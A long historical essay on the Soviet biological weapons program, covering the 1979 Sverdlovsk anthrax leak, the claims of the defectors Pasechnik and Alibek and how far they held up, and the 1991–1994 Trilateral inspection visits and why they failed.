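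The movements of five reservists helped date the leak. They lived and worked in other parts of the city but had attended daytime classes that week at an army base next to Compound 19. According to relatives and one man's diary, the classes began on Monday 2 April. The first known victim fell ill on 4 April, so the spores probably escaped between those dates. Weather records from the city's airport show that in that period the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April, from early morning until evening. For the rest of the month, it came from that direction in fewer than 2 percent of readings.

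Anthrax had killed livestock in six villages, all along an extension of the same line, up to 50 km into the countryside. So the straight line Meselson had seen in 1980 was the path of the wind. Burgasov supplied some of the documents on the animal deaths, which had been central to the Soviet account.

If everyone inhaled the spores on 2 April, the slowest fatal case took 43 days to develop. Experiments on monkeys had shown that spores can survive in the lungs for many weeks, so a single release could explain six weeks of illness without contaminated meat.

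The Russian pathologists who had done the autopsies published their findings in 1993 and also concluded that the victims had inhaled the bacteria. Their slides showed the damage typical of inhalation anthrax in the area between the lungs. At a 1986 meeting, Soviet doctors had stressed that the inner surface of the lungs was undamaged, but Meselson's notes from the meeting also record black, dead lymph nodes around the lungs. He wrote in the same notes that he was not a specialist, and a specialist might have seen why the lymph nodes mattered.

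Some documents mention a sheep slaughtered on 28 March and another that died on 3 April. The first, and perhaps the second, died too early to have been killed by spores released on 2 April. The team found no confirmed diagnosis in animals before 5 April. Livestock in the region often had anthrax, so an unrelated case or two would not be remarkable, and it could not explain why the human victims were located along the wind's path.

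### How much escaped

The map showed where the spores came from but not what Compound 19 was doing with them. Meselson and colleagues estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram had been released. The range is wide because animal experiments gave conflicting results on how easily the spores cause disease. A gram or less could have come from lawful defensive research. American weapons specialists thought the estimate absurdly low and believed pounds had escaped. Former Soviet officials later said that the compound had produced anthrax on an industrial scale and that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter.

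Genetic studies of the preserved tissue have added a little evidence. *Single Nucleotide Polymorphism Typing of Bacillus anthracis from Sverdlovsk Tissue* placed the dominant strain in a large group found across Europe and Asia. That is consistent with claims that the army's strain came from a rodent caught in the Russian city of Kirov in the 1950s, but the group is so widespread that a local cow might also have carried a strain from it. Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, sequenced the whole genome, which allows a much finer comparison with other strains. Genetics can identify a strain's relatives, but the case for a leak still rests mainly on where the victims were, the wind direction and the autopsies.

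### Why the story lasted

Much of what the Soviet doctors said was true. Animals had died of anthrax, as they often did in that region, and officials had confiscated and burned meat. But the doctors gave a false order of events, because the cloud had infected the animals and the people at about the same time. To show this, an investigator had to learn from the families where each victim had been on a particular Monday.

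No foreign investigator could visit Sverdlovsk, because it was a restricted military area and Moscow refused requests. In March 1980 the State Department proposed confidential talks between medical specialists. The next month American diplomats worried that Moscow might instead invite the World Health Organization to investigate on terms that kept foreign experts out of the city.

Soviet officials called the outbreak an internal health matter and therefore outside the treaty's duty to consult. Around 1982, government lawyers in Washington studied how to bring formal charges, but Moscow still had its veto in the Security Council. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg's 1986 memo, *Anthrax Epidemic in Sverdlovsk 1979, and Soviet Compliance*, listed the outbreak among the main incidents that had weakened confidence in Soviet compliance. When the Soviet Union joined the new exchange of information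 in 1987, it declared the Sverdlovsk facility and said that researchers there studied how diseases spread but held no pathogens.

American secrecy also prolonged the argument. Einsel advised that the government could say little in public beyond the 1986 pamphlet, which contained some of its least reliable claims. Scientists weighing the two accounts could question the detailed Soviet one but mostly had to take the American one on trust.

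### What Russian officials have said since

Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, was the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. In February 1992 he told President George Bush that an accident at a biological weapons facility had caused the outbreak, and in May he told a newspaper that the KGB had admitted "our military development was the cause". He said he had complained to the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, and believed the production facilities had been scrapped, but later learned that the work had moved to another region. Yeltsin offered no documents and was repeating what the KGB had told him. His statement mattered mainly because a Russian president had no obvious reason to invent it. A law of April 1992 promised the victims' families better pensions, but Wampler and Blanton wrote in 2001 that these had apparently never been paid.

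The military did not agree with him. Officials at Compound 19 said they had been developing a vaccine in 1979 and knew of no leak. The head of the committee that Yeltsin created to oversee disarmament also doubted that the facility was the source and promised an investigation, but its results had not appeared by late 1994.

In a 1998 interview, Lieutenant General Valentin Yevstigneyev, a senior Defense Ministry official, suggested that someone had burned infected cow carcasses in a brick factory and that its chimney had spread the spores. He also said that he had compared three explanations on a computer, and that deliberate sabotage to discredit the institute had scored higher than either a natural epidemic or an accident there. As evidence, he said that people had fallen ill 50 km away while nobody on the base had. But Meselson and colleagues had already found that only animals had caught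 anthrax at that distance, and that five of the dead had lived inside Compound 19.

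## What the defectors Pasechnik and Alibek revealed

In late October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and became the first senior member of the Soviet weapons program to speak to a Western government. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy director, left for the United States in 1992. Much of what outsiders know about the program comes from these two men, and some of their claims have held up far better than others.

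### What Western governments believed before 1989

In 1969 the CIA thought the Soviet Union unlikely to start a biological war. According to Smithson, its analysts believed the Soviet military doubted the weapons' value because their effects were slow and unpredictable and the general population was vulnerable to them. The analysts also thought Moscow could defend itself and retaliate in kind, and that front-line commanders might get permission to use the weapons during a retreat. President Nixon drew on this analysis that November when he renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile.

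Smithson calls the estimate far off the mark, mainly because Alibek later described Soviet plans to use the weapons in a total war. But those plans date from the 1980s, and the analysts may have been roughly right about what the generals thought in 1969. Smithson also writes that Soviet military leaders lost interest in biological weapons in the late 1960s, once they had a strong nuclear force. Leitenberg's slides for the University of Maryland (2013) describe the Defense Ministry as unenthusiastic even about the new program. The analysts could not have foreseen that Ovchinnikov and a few other scientists would win over the political leadership two years later. Afterward they received little information that could have corrected the estimate. In their history of the program, Leitenberg and Zilinskas rate American intelligence from the 1970s as "meager and often of dubious value", and that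 from the 1980s as only somewhat better.

By 1985 American analysts suspected much more. The CIA's *Soviet Program for Development of New BCW Agents* (1985), a memorandum coordinated among several intelligence agencies, described a program to make new agents by genetic engineering. The analysts believed that secret institutes kept small seed cultures to send to civilian microbiology plants when the leadership wanted weapons, and that the plants could probably convert to weapons production in days to weeks. Alibek later described a similar standby system from the inside.

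The analysts wrote that the institutes were "reportedly" to work in this way, and admitted that no data firmly tied the new agents to the testing they had observed. They also saw that the Soviet Union could limit itself to work that looked defensive and still be only months away from having weapons, so even an accurate description of the program might not have proved a breach of the treaty. Censors have cut most of the substance from the declassified text. What remains does not name Biopreparat, but it does name Ovchinnikov as head of a council that coordinated civilian biotechnology.

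Policymakers had reasons to distrust such reports. The 1985 analysts treated the use of "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia as proven, although Meselson and other scientists were disputing it. Anyone who doubted that accusation had grounds to doubt the next one from the same agencies. Christopher Davis, who joined Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff in 1987, recalled in the Frontline interview *Dr. Christopher Davis* that academics had criticized the intelligence services heavily and that nobody wanted to criticize a superpower openly without being very sure. He said many people also believed that biological weapons did not work, since the Americans had given them up. By the mid-to-late 1980s, Davis and his colleagues were convinced that a large offensive program existed, but they had, in his words, "quite a lot of the bones" and little detail about the weapons themselves.

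### What Pasechnik could know

Pasechnik ran the Institute of Highly Pure Biopreparations, one of Biopreparat's four main research institutes. As director, he knew what his staff were working on and who had ordered it. He also knew that Biopreparat's civilian label was false, which most of its employees could not have proved.

Pasechnik's knowledge had limits too, since even Biopreparat's managers were excluded from top-level decisions. He was in a position to know that the program's scientists were trying to improve plague as a weapon, but he could only have heard or inferred what the army meant to do with it. He may also have had only a partial view of the program's size. According to an Irish Times obituary, *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons*, he described a network that employed several thousand scientists and technicians, whereas Alibek later put the number of Biopreparat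 staff in the program at about 30,000. The numbers may not conflict, because Alibek's total presumably included many people who were not scientists.

### How the British tested his account

Davis told Frontline that his heart sank when he read the first message about Pasechnik. British analysts had debated whether any Soviet program was for the battlefield or strategic, meaning it could decide a whole war. The message pointed to a strategic one. Plague and smallpox spread from person to person, so an attacker could infect part of a city and let the disease spread to the rest.

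Pasechnik's debriefing lasted months. Davis worked with colleagues from other fields, including David Kelly, a microbiologist from Porton Down, the British defense laboratory, and the British brought in the Americans very early. In such interviews, specialists can ask for technical detail that an impostor would struggle to invent, return to the same point weeks later, and compare the answers with evidence the witness has never seen. Pasechnik's account fitted the fragments of intelligence that Davis and his colleagues already had. But interviews alone could not establish what happened at sites where Pasechnik had never worked, and no Western official had yet been inside any of them.

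Better evidence existed in Moscow, where the British could not see it. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) contains translations of internal Soviet papers that Hoffman had used for his book *The Dead Hand*. They came from Vitaly Katayev, a staff member of the Party's Central Committee. The papers show that officials expected Pasechnik to expose them and began preparing for questions. A memo of 19 December 1989 records a decision to keep blaming the Sverdlovsk outbreak on natural causes. On 5 January the Foreign Ministry proposed telling the West that Sverdlovsk was under investigation and offering to exchange some information. Dmitri Yazov, the defense minister, objected that an exchange would contradict the Soviet Union's claim that it had never had biological weapons. Within a day the Foreign Ministry withdrew what it called "unfortunate ambiguous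 wording".

These papers are a valuable check on what Pasechnik said because the officials who wrote them were addressing each other and had no reason to help him. But they are not wholly reliable. On 15 May 1990 Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of the defense industry, sent Gorbachev a letter about the program, which Hoffman describes as a very selective account. According to the University of Maryland slides, Zaikov claimed that the Americans were doing the same thing. He also wrote that by 1985 the Defense Ministry had had 12 "recipes and means for using them", an admission he had little reason to invent.

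### What changed in London and Washington

Pasechnik's evidence allowed the two governments to protest about the whole program and not only about Sverdlovsk, though they took more than six months to do it. President Bush met Gorbachev at Malta in early December 1989 and did not mention biological weapons. Bush and the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, authorized a protest the following April. The two ambassadors delivered it in Moscow on 14 May, and Zaikov's letter to Gorbachev followed the next day. (Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, his testimony to Congress, puts the protest in March, but the Soviet papers support the later date.)

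On 17 May the American secretary of state, James Baker, rode with Eduard Shevardnadze to visit a monastery at Zagorsk, a town that also housed a military virus institute. With only two interpreters in the car, Baker handed him a paper on what the United States knew. Shevardnadze said he did not think it could be true but would check. Katayev's papers show that Shevardnadze had already taken part in discussions about concealment, though he did not know everything. In August he told Baker, reading from prepared notes, that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons. He later hinted in his memoirs that he regretted this denial.

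Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which senior American and British officials pressed Gorbachev or Shevardnadze. Gorbachev first said he would find out, then denied having biological weapons and said he had heard the Americans had them. The Western governments kept all this private to avoid weakening him at home. The Spectator (1993) claimed to be the first British publication to print Pasechnik's name, more than three years after he arrived. In the meantime, independent scientists could not test what he had told the intelligence services, and the governments could not use it to answer public doubts about Sverdlovsk. The pressure led to a first visit to four Soviet sites in January 1991.

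### What Alibek added

Alibek had seen much more of the Soviet program than Pasechnik. He joined it in 1975, ran the production plant at Stepnogorsk in the 1980s, and spent his last four years as Biopreparat's first deputy director. When he arrived in the United States, Bill Patrick, who had helped run the American weapons program until 1969, questioned him for the CIA. "It scared the hell out of me," Patrick said later, according to an Associated Press report carried as CBS News' *Defector* (1998).

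Alibek described how the military, the ministries and Biopreparat were connected, which plants would make what in a war, and how many people the system employed. He also described how agents were categorized by target, with some meant for distant cities and others for troops and supply lines behind the front. He said he had updated these categories in 1989 with the general in charge of the 15th Directorate. He wrote a classified study for the US government and stayed out of the newspapers until 1998.

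Saxon (2001), in *Vladimir Pasechnik, 64, Germ Expert Who Defected*, wrote that Alibek had confirmed Pasechnik's revelations. Alibek did confirm the essentials, but the two accounts were less independent than they appear. American diplomats had repeatedly given the Soviet side summaries of Pasechnik's claims, and Alibek had handled Moscow's reply to the May 1990 protest. By 1992 he had probably learned much of what the West already believed. His agreement with Pasechnik is therefore the strongest evidence where he added details that the diplomats had not passed on.

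### Claims that others confirmed

The central claim, that Biopreparat was a front for an offensive program, no longer depends on either defector. Boris Yeltsin's government admitted the program in 1992, and Zaikov's letter shows that Soviet leaders had discussed it among themselves. Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed about a dozen other former weapons scientists, who described the same secrecy and cover stories. Another member of Pasechnik's institute defected in 1992 and contributed to the evidence that the program was still running that September.

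Visitors also confirmed what Alibek had claimed about Stepnogorsk, a plant he had managed. Americans gained access through the Cooperative Threat Reduction program, under which the United States helped former Soviet republics dismantle weapons. One building held ten fermenters, each four stories high. Smithson writes that it could have made 300 metric tons of anthrax in ten months.

Leitenberg estimates that the Soviet Union had seven or eight such standby plants, which together could have started making thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order. The figures are roughly consistent, since eight plants as large as Stepnogorsk would produce about 2,400 tons in ten months. But Leitenberg also drew on former insiders, so his estimate is not a fully independent check.

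### Tonnages and missiles

Visitors' observations at Stepnogorsk answer much of the CIA's and the Pentagon's doubt about Alibek's capacity figures. They do little to settle how much agent the Soviet Union made each year, because a clean fermenter looks the same whether it ran for a month the year before or not at all. Smithson's annual figures, which include 20 tons of smallpox and two of plague, rest largely on Alibek's account, and the production records that could test them remain closed.

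Public accounts often confuse production capacity with stocks. In 1998 Alibek told the *New York Times* that the Soviet Union could have mounted "hundreds of tons" of anthrax on intercontinental missiles at several days' notice. The standby system was designed to make large permanent stocks unnecessary, although some stocks certainly existed, so his statement does not imply that hundreds of tons were always ready.

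Alibek's missile claims are less well supported. Leitenberg's University of Maryland slides report that his claim about the SS-18 missile does not appear in his debriefings, and that American intelligence does not believe the system existed. Alibek dated the decision to use the SS-18 to 1988, but according to the slides, work on it had begun in the 1970s and then stalled. Leitenberg allows that there may have been one test with an older missile, the SS-11, between 1974 and 1979. He told Congress that the weapons the Soviet military built were for medium bombers, which could not reach any part of the United States except Alaska. If so, the likely targets were Europe and China.

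Alibek's claim about the SS-18 remains unsettled. Davis, who had seen British intelligence on the subject, accepted in his Frontline interview that Soviet scientists could put living microbes on an intercontinental missile. He gave no evidence there, but he may have had sources that Leitenberg lacked. Still, the claim's absence from Alibek's debriefings casts doubt on it. Perhaps nobody asked him about the SS-18 in 1992, but it is harder to believe that the CIA never asked a deputy director of Biopreparat how the weapons were to reach America.

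Alibek's claim that Soviet scientists had genetically combined smallpox with other viruses is also disputed. Davis said that such work was probably "at the edge" of what the program was attempting, and that any weapons program has people exploring future designs. The director of Vector, the Siberian virus institute, acknowledged experiments only with vaccinia, the much milder relative of smallpox used in vaccines. Leitenberg found that the stocks in 1990 still consisted of unmodified strains, although newer agents had passed their tests. So Alibek may have been right about research that never led to a weapon.

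### What nobody has checked

The largest gap in what is known concerns the military's own laboratories. American and European aid programs opened the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites, but no outsider had inspected the three main Defense Ministry institutes by the time Leitenberg testified in 2014. Neither defector had run those institutes. Pasechnik suggested that Soviet doctrine may have included secretly spreading disease in cities so that Moscow could deny responsibility. A later Russian intelligence report described covert attacks on crops and livestock, so Russian officials had considered something similar, but the report does not confirm his suggestion.

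Alibek's claims about Russia after 1992 are also unconfirmed. He told RFE/RL (1998), the American-funded broadcaster, that Russia was still studying, developing and producing biological weapons under the guise of defense, which Russian officials denied. He had left the program about six years earlier, so he was relying on other people's reports or on his knowledge of how the old system worked. He was more cautious elsewhere. Days before he spoke to RFE/RL, the *New York Times* had reported that he believed a vestige of the program survived, and in his memoir the next year he wrote that the danger from its work had "sharply diminished".

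According to the CBS News report, officials who dealt with Alibek found him credible on the structure of the program from 1975 to 1991 but less reliable on political and military matters that he knew only second-hand. This distinction seems sensible and fits his claims about Stepnogorsk and the SS-18, since he had run the Stepnogorsk plant but would have had to learn about the missile from the military.

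### Alibek's incentives

Alibek had more to gain from a frightening story as the years passed. When he testified to Congress in May 1998 (Alibek 1998, *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*), he was a program manager at Battelle, a research contractor. His memoir appeared the following year. The Los Angeles Times' *Selling the threat of bioterrorism* later reported that he had helped win about $28 million in federal grants and contracts. He was also raising money for a drug factory in Ukraine and hoped to sell antivirals and antibiotics to the American emergency stockpile. He told the newspaper that a biological attack could kill "hundreds of millions, if not billions" of people. Alibek said he had wanted to raise awareness, and he may well have believed his own warnings.

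These interests give the most reason for caution about claims he made after 1998 that would increase demand for his products, such as how deadly an attack would be or what Russia was still doing. They cast much less doubt on what he told the CIA about Biopreparat's organization in 1992, before he had a book or a company. But a newly arrived defector also needs his hosts to find him valuable, and he may misrepresent his own part in the work. American officials were later misled by the false stories of Curveball, an Iraqi informant.

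Like Alibek, Pasechnik needed to be useful when he arrived, but he became a much less public figure. He is therefore harder to accuse of salesmanship, but his account is also harder to check because most of what he told the British remains classified. Historians know it mainly through the officials who questioned him.

### How rarely an insider got out

Biopreparat rarely lost a senior insider. About 30,000 of its employees worked on weapons, and Pasechnik defected sixteen years after its founding in 1973. By a crude estimate, that is one director-level defector in 30,000 × 16 = 480,000 person-years of work. At that rate, a program with 3,000 staff would run for 160 years before losing one.

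The sum is only a rough guide. Biopreparat did not begin with 30,000 people, and if its staff grew steadily from almost nothing, the total is nearer 240,000 person-years. The figure of 30,000 also comes largely from Alibek, who wasn't entirely consistent. He told Congress that Biopreparat had over half of the program's personnel, but 30,000 is only 46 percent of the usual total of 65,000.

Compartmentalization matters even more, because most employees had little to reveal. At Vector, 30 of 4,200 staff held the top clearance. If that share applied everywhere, only about 214 of the 30,000 staff could have described the weapons work as a whole, and over sixteen years they would account for some 3,400 person-years. The leak rate per person-year would then be 140 times higher than if all 30,000 were counted. A government therefore lowers its risk far more by clearing fewer people for the full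 secret than by cutting its total staff.

A single defection is also very weak evidence about the defection rate. If the true rate were three times higher, there would be about a 15 percent chance of seeing exactly one defector, and if it were ten times lower, about a 9 percent chance. The rate also varied with how well the KGB could keep people in. Alibek and the scientist from Pasechnik's institute both got out in 1992, soon after the Soviet state collapsed. Two defectors in one year, from a staff of at most 30,000, is about thirty times the rate of the previous sixteen years.

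The count also leaves out informants who knew less. Smithson notes that four Soviet informants contributed to a 1980 American assessment of the Sverdlovsk outbreak, and the most useful was a doctor who had spoken with colleagues treating the patients. Such informants made Western analysts suspicious years before Pasechnik arrived, but they could not explain what Compound 19 was for. According to the University of Maryland slides, the Carter and Reagan administrations sent Moscow six or seven formal protests over the outbreak, and the Soviet Foreign Ministry replied that the Americans were harming the treaty.

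## The visits to Soviet sites, 1991 to 1994

The protests that followed Pasechnik's defection got Western visitors into Soviet sites, which years of complaints about Sverdlovsk had failed to do. In January 1991 a joint American and British team entered four Biopreparat institutes, and by March 1994 each side had hosted eight visits. The visitors concluded that Pasechnik had told the truth about the places they saw. But they never got into a Russian military institute, and the talks stopped in 1996 without establishing whether the weapons program had ended.

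Most public knowledge of the visits comes from David Kelly, the Porton Down microbiologist who had helped question Pasechnik. He took part in all the visits and described them in *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002). The dates and sites in the table come from his account.

| Date | Host | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | Soviet Union | Leningrad, Lyubuchany, Obolensk, Koltsovo |
| December 1991 | United States | Dugway, Fort Detrick, Pine Bluff, Swiftwater |
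| October 1993 | Russia | Pokrov, Berdsk |
| January 1994 | Russia | Omutninsk, Obolensk |
| February 1994 | United States | Vigo, Groton, Plum Island |
| March 1994 | Britain | Liverpool |

### Why Moscow let them in

Shevardnadze offered the visits in August 1990, in the same reply to Baker in which he denied that the Soviet Union had biological weapons. According to Hoffman, officials had prepared the reply in Zaikov's office in the last days of July. Their draft, *Comrade Shevardnadze's response to J. Baker's memo* (1990), offered access to any biological facility that Baker had named and invited American scientists to work there that year. The final notes, *Biological weapons*, added a proposal for joint research on defense.

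Shevardnadze's stated reason was that his country's credibility and prestige were at stake. Soviet leaders may also have thought the risk was small, because they were already getting rid of the most incriminating items. According to Leitenberg's University of Maryland slides, the Soviets destroyed the weapons stocks and removed the machines that filled bomblets between 1989 and 1991. Refusing would have looked like an admission, and might have led the Americans and British to make their accusations public.

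Gorbachev had already made a partial admission when Thatcher raised the subject on 8 June. Hoffman quotes his answer in slides published by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2011): "Apparently, we have facilities working in this field, but not quite in this direction." That was close to the closed legend, which held that secret institutes worked only on defense. His later invitation covered facilities associated with Biopreparat, so it excluded the army's own institutes from the start.

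### Five months to prepare

The team arrived five months after Shevardnadze's offer. Negotiators first had to agree on which institutes the team would visit, how long each visit would last, how many people could come, which vaccinations they needed, what they could record, and where each site began and ended. Kelly wrote that these talks gave the Soviet authorities time to clean up the sites and prepare a cover story for each. Alibek, who took part on the Soviet side, confirmed after he defected that his colleagues had deceived the visitors before and during the visits.

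The program was still running at the time. According to Leitenberg, advanced research had not stopped, and officials expected production to continue until mid-1991. Hoffman's account of the Soviet papers describes decisions to go on concealing the program, but not a plan to restart work once the visitors had left. Officials would not have needed such a plan if the work had never stopped.

### Inside the four institutes

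The visiting team had at most 15 members, including interpreters and support staff, and little experience checking arms agreements. It chose institutes that Pasechnik knew well, so members could compare what they saw and heard with what he had told them.

At Obolensk, south of Moscow, officials kept the team out of the plague laboratories and some of the aerosol chambers, which are sealed enclosures for studying airborne microbes. They cited quarantine rules, which Kelly considered a pretext. Scuffles broke out over another chamber, built for tests with explosives. Kelly believed the officials resisted because a closer look would have revealed offensive work.

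At Koltsovo, the Siberian site of Vector, technical staff admitted to researching smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. By international agreement, only two laboratories, in Atlanta and Moscow, were supposed to keep the smallpox virus, and the officials could not properly explain why it was at Koltsovo. They could not account for experiments on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in a chamber that could also handle explosive releases.

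Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad had similar chambers, which the hosts said were for agricultural projects. They said milling machines inside containment equipment were for grinding salt, and they misrepresented studies on producing plague. Kelly also listed the institute at Lyubuchany, which he called the Institute of Immunology at Chekhov, but he did not describe what the team found there.

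The chambers alone did not prove a violation, since a defensive program also needs them to test vaccines and masks. But at Leningrad the hosts gave civilian explanations that a specialist could judge on the spot, such as grinding salt, which does not require containment. The smallpox admission was useful for a similar reason, because the technicians contradicted the account senior officials had prepared.

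Kelly conceded that the visits produced no "smoking gun". The team could not work with documents, argued with its hosts over taking samples, and had too little time to pursue any question in detail. Its reports are still classified, so outsiders depend on participants such as Kelly, who worked for one of the accusing governments. Alibek, who was on the Soviet side, confirmed the deception, which makes Kelly's account of it much more credible.

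### The Soviet team in America

By late 1990 Soviet negotiators were asking for visits in return. In October 1991 they named four American sites. Three were military sites that had contributed to the old American weapons program, and the fourth, the Salk Institute's plant at Swiftwater, Pennsylvania, made vaccines for the armed forces. Alibek was on the team that visited the four sites in December.

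The Soviet team found decaying storage bunkers, fermenters and derelict weapons-filling lines at Pine Bluff, Arkansas. At Fort Detrick, Maryland, they saw a small production capability and partly dismantled aerosol chambers. The test grids at Dugway, Utah, still worked, and Kelly explained that the Americans had used them for defensive studies around the time of the 1991 Gulf War. The team claimed that the United States was keeping a weapons capability in reserve.

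Kelly called this an obvious attempt to match the accusations against Moscow. It probably was, but an inspector at Dugway faced much the same problem as one at Obolensk, since a working test grid can serve defense or offense. The derelict filling lines at Pine Bluff pointed to an abandoned program, as did the public record that the United States had finished destroying its stocks by mid-1971. According to Leitenberg, Soviet officials of ministerial rank who were invited to see the converted sites were dismissive.

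American intelligence may also have encouraged Soviet suspicions. Leitenberg describes a deception operation, run in part by the FBI, that fed false information to Soviet intelligence from about 1965 to mid-1971. After 1969 it included the claim that the United States had kept a secret offensive program. He found no trace of the claim in the Politburo papers, and none of his informants had heard of it, so it may have had little influence on Soviet policy. Still, any Soviet officer who had seen the false reports would have had reason to think that Pine Bluff did not account for the whole American program.

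### Yeltsin's admission

The Soviet Union dissolved in the same month as the American visits. Around that time the Americans gave the Russian foreign minister, Andrei Kozyrev, a CIA memorandum on the program, and one of Yeltsin's deputies gave Yeltsin a good report on it. According to Leitenberg, American pressure then forced Yeltsin to acknowledge the program publicly in early 1992. Yeltsin also told the Americans and British privately that Soviet officials had lied to them.

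Among those officials, Yevstigneyev, the general who later blamed Sverdlovsk on saboteurs, and Yuri Kalinin, the head of Biopreparat, recommended that Russia continue the program. On 28 February Yeltsin set up a commission to oversee disarmament, and on 11 April he decreed an end to the program. He promised to dismiss four officials, including Yevstigneyev, Kalinin, and Kuntsevich, whom he had chosen to lead the commission, but he never did. According to *Russia Biological Overview*, a profile by the American nonprofit NTI, many of the officers who had run the Soviet program went on to control Russia's biological defense and the disarmament commission.

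Russia also had to declare the program to the other treaty parties on Form F, which covered offensive and defensive work since 1946. Leitenberg calls Russia's 1992 declaration a débâcle, and wrote in 2013 that Russia had still not provided a summary that met the requirements. Kelly thought the form was too limited because it required information only on research and development. Even an honest declaration might have revealed little about how much agent the factories had made.

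### The September 1992 statement

That August, Western governments received new information from another defector about violations at Pasechnik's old institute. The British foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, and the American deputy secretary of state, Lawrence Eagleburger, protested on 22 August. Officials of the three countries met in Moscow on 10 and 11 September. On 14 September their governments issued a joint statement, usually called the Trilateral Agreement.

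In the Trilateral Statement, Russia declared that it had stopped offensive research, dismantled production lines, closed test facilities, and dissolved the Defense Ministry department responsible. It promised to clarify its Form F and to admit visitors to any non-military biological site at any time, provided they protected commercial secrets. Leitenberg says it also promised access to military sites, while Kelly says negotiators still had to work out procedures for that access. Both accounts could be right if Russia agreed to military access in principle and left the terms for later.

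The parties disagreed about reciprocity from the beginning. The agreement provided for visits in all three countries, but the Los Angeles Times (1992) quoted an American official who dismissed a reciprocal gesture. He said Russia had to deal with 20 years of Soviet violations, while the United States had been "in full compliance". Russian officials said they had invited the Americans and British to tour the institute in St Petersburg (formerly Leningrad) immediately. The Western governments declined because they needed time to prepare.

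Yeltsin ordered an inquiry into the institute, and senior Russian academics carried it out from 18 to 21 November. American and British observers attended and, according to Kelly, ended up asking the questions while the Russian investigators watched. The academics concluded that nothing improper was happening. The observers were frustrated by how superficial the inquiry was and by the work the institute was still doing.

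Outsiders could not weigh these competing judgments. In January 1993 the British MP Paul Flynn asked the government to publish its letter to Yeltsin. The minister, Douglas Hogg, replied that the exchanges were confidential and the government had no plans to publish them, according to Hansard (1993), the official record of Parliament.

### The visits of 1993 and 1994

Under the new rules a host got 24 hours' notice, or sometimes a weekend, when visitors gave notice on a Friday for Monday. Kelly thought the Russian sites had clearly prepared anyway. They were government facilities, and the government knew that visits were coming.

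In May 1993 the three sides also agreed on how to protect commercial secrets. Hosts had to brief the visitors and provide staff who were allowed to discuss past work. In return, the visitors accepted limits on recording and sampling. These limits introduced "managed access", in which a host may restrict what inspectors see as long as it can satisfy them in other ways. Kelly concluded that managed access had failed, because it works only when the host cooperates fully. When a host already under suspicion covers something up, inspectors suspect the worst.

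Disputes over site boundaries were more damaging. The agreement allowed the visitors only four sites in the round, and the plants at Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other organizations that the visitors also wanted to see. At Pokrov, the Russians denied that the veterinary institute was connected to an associated research institute. The two sides agreed to define sites by their legal boundaries, so a neighboring organization counted as a separate site even if its work was connected. The Russians would let the visitors see it only if they gave up another visit.

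Even so, Kelly reported that Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk all contained evidence of work since 1975. The visitors saw hardened buildings for large-scale production, aerosol chambers, space for weapons-filling lines, and far more containment than the plants' current work required. This was better evidence than the individual rooms at Leningrad, because a veterinary institute might need containment or an aerosol chamber but has little reason to make its products in a building that can survive an attack. As with the fermenters at Stepnogorsk, the visitors could not tell from this whether anyone was still using the equipment for weapons.

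Russian teams made their return visits in February and March 1994. At Vigo, Indiana, then owned by the drug company Pfizer, they found the remains of a plant that the Americans had equipped during the Second World War to produce anthrax and fill weapons. The remains clearly dated from the 1940s. Pfizer was worried about its commercial secrets at Vigo and at Groton, Connecticut, and admitted the Russians only after Vice President Al Gore intervened. Kelly thought the visits unlikely to harm the company's business, but they turned American drug makers against inspections.

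The visit to Evans Medical in Liverpool went much better. The Russians suspected the company of making anthrax, but it had packaged anthrax vaccine, made elsewhere, for British troops in the Gulf War. With advisers from the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence, the company gave the Russians the access they asked for and, in Kelly's view, demonstrated that it had never done anything the treaty prohibits. So a lawful plant could clear itself even when its work had looked suspicious.

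### How the talks collapsed

The three governments next tried to write "Rules of the Road" for further visits, including visits to military sites. In London in April 1994 the Americans and British gave a confidential account of their own past weapons programs. The Russians did not reciprocate, and their presentation in Moscow that October fell far short of what the other two had expected. The draft rules limited each visit to two days, defined sites narrowly, and required both sides to agree on the objectives beforehand.

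Some of Russia's complaints were reasonable. Kelly himself noted that reciprocity is a normal feature of arms control inspections, and that it helped directors of secret institutes accept foreign visitors. The visitors had to hand over a statement of their concerns before each visit, but they sent their findings only to Washington and London, so the Russians had no written conclusions to answer. When the negotiators divided up the visits, they also never made clear whether the United States and Britain counted as one party or two.

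Kelly objected to reciprocity because the Americans and British were investigating a suspected violation, which is by nature one-sided. Reciprocity shifted attention to Western sites, even though Russia had many more suspicious ones. If each further visit had to be matched, seeing the rest of Biopreparat's roughly 40 facilities would have meant opening more than 30 additional American and British sites. Kelly thought tougher negotiation at the start might have avoided this.

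Leitenberg is less charitable, arguing that the Russian military and the Military-Industrial Commission ended the process by insisting that negotiators settle every definition before anyone visited a military site. The Russians said the lack of such rules had led to false accusations. They also demanded access to American military medical laboratories overseas. According to Leitenberg, defense officials reversed whatever Russian diplomats conceded. If Russia had only wanted fair rules, it could have shown good faith by fully describing its past program, as the United States and Britain had done, without opening any buildings.

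Western governments also lost interest, because Russia was resisting and Washington and London had other business with Moscow that seemed more likely to succeed. The last event Kelly records is an April 1996 letter from the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, to the American secretary of state, Warren Christopher, who never answered it.

### What became of the program

Kelly thought the process had encouraged Yeltsin's admission and influenced his decision to give up the right Moscow had reserved under the Geneva Protocol to retaliate in kind against a biological attack. After the visits, some equipment at Obolensk was gone, and Berdsk and Omutninsk had changed what they made. But Kelly was unsure how much of this the inspectors had caused, because institutes were running out of money and needed civilian work. Smithson likewise writes that spending cuts in 1991 essentially halted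 the weapons work before the newest agents reached production. By Russia's own account, the offensive program lasted until March 1992, more than a year after the first team's visit.

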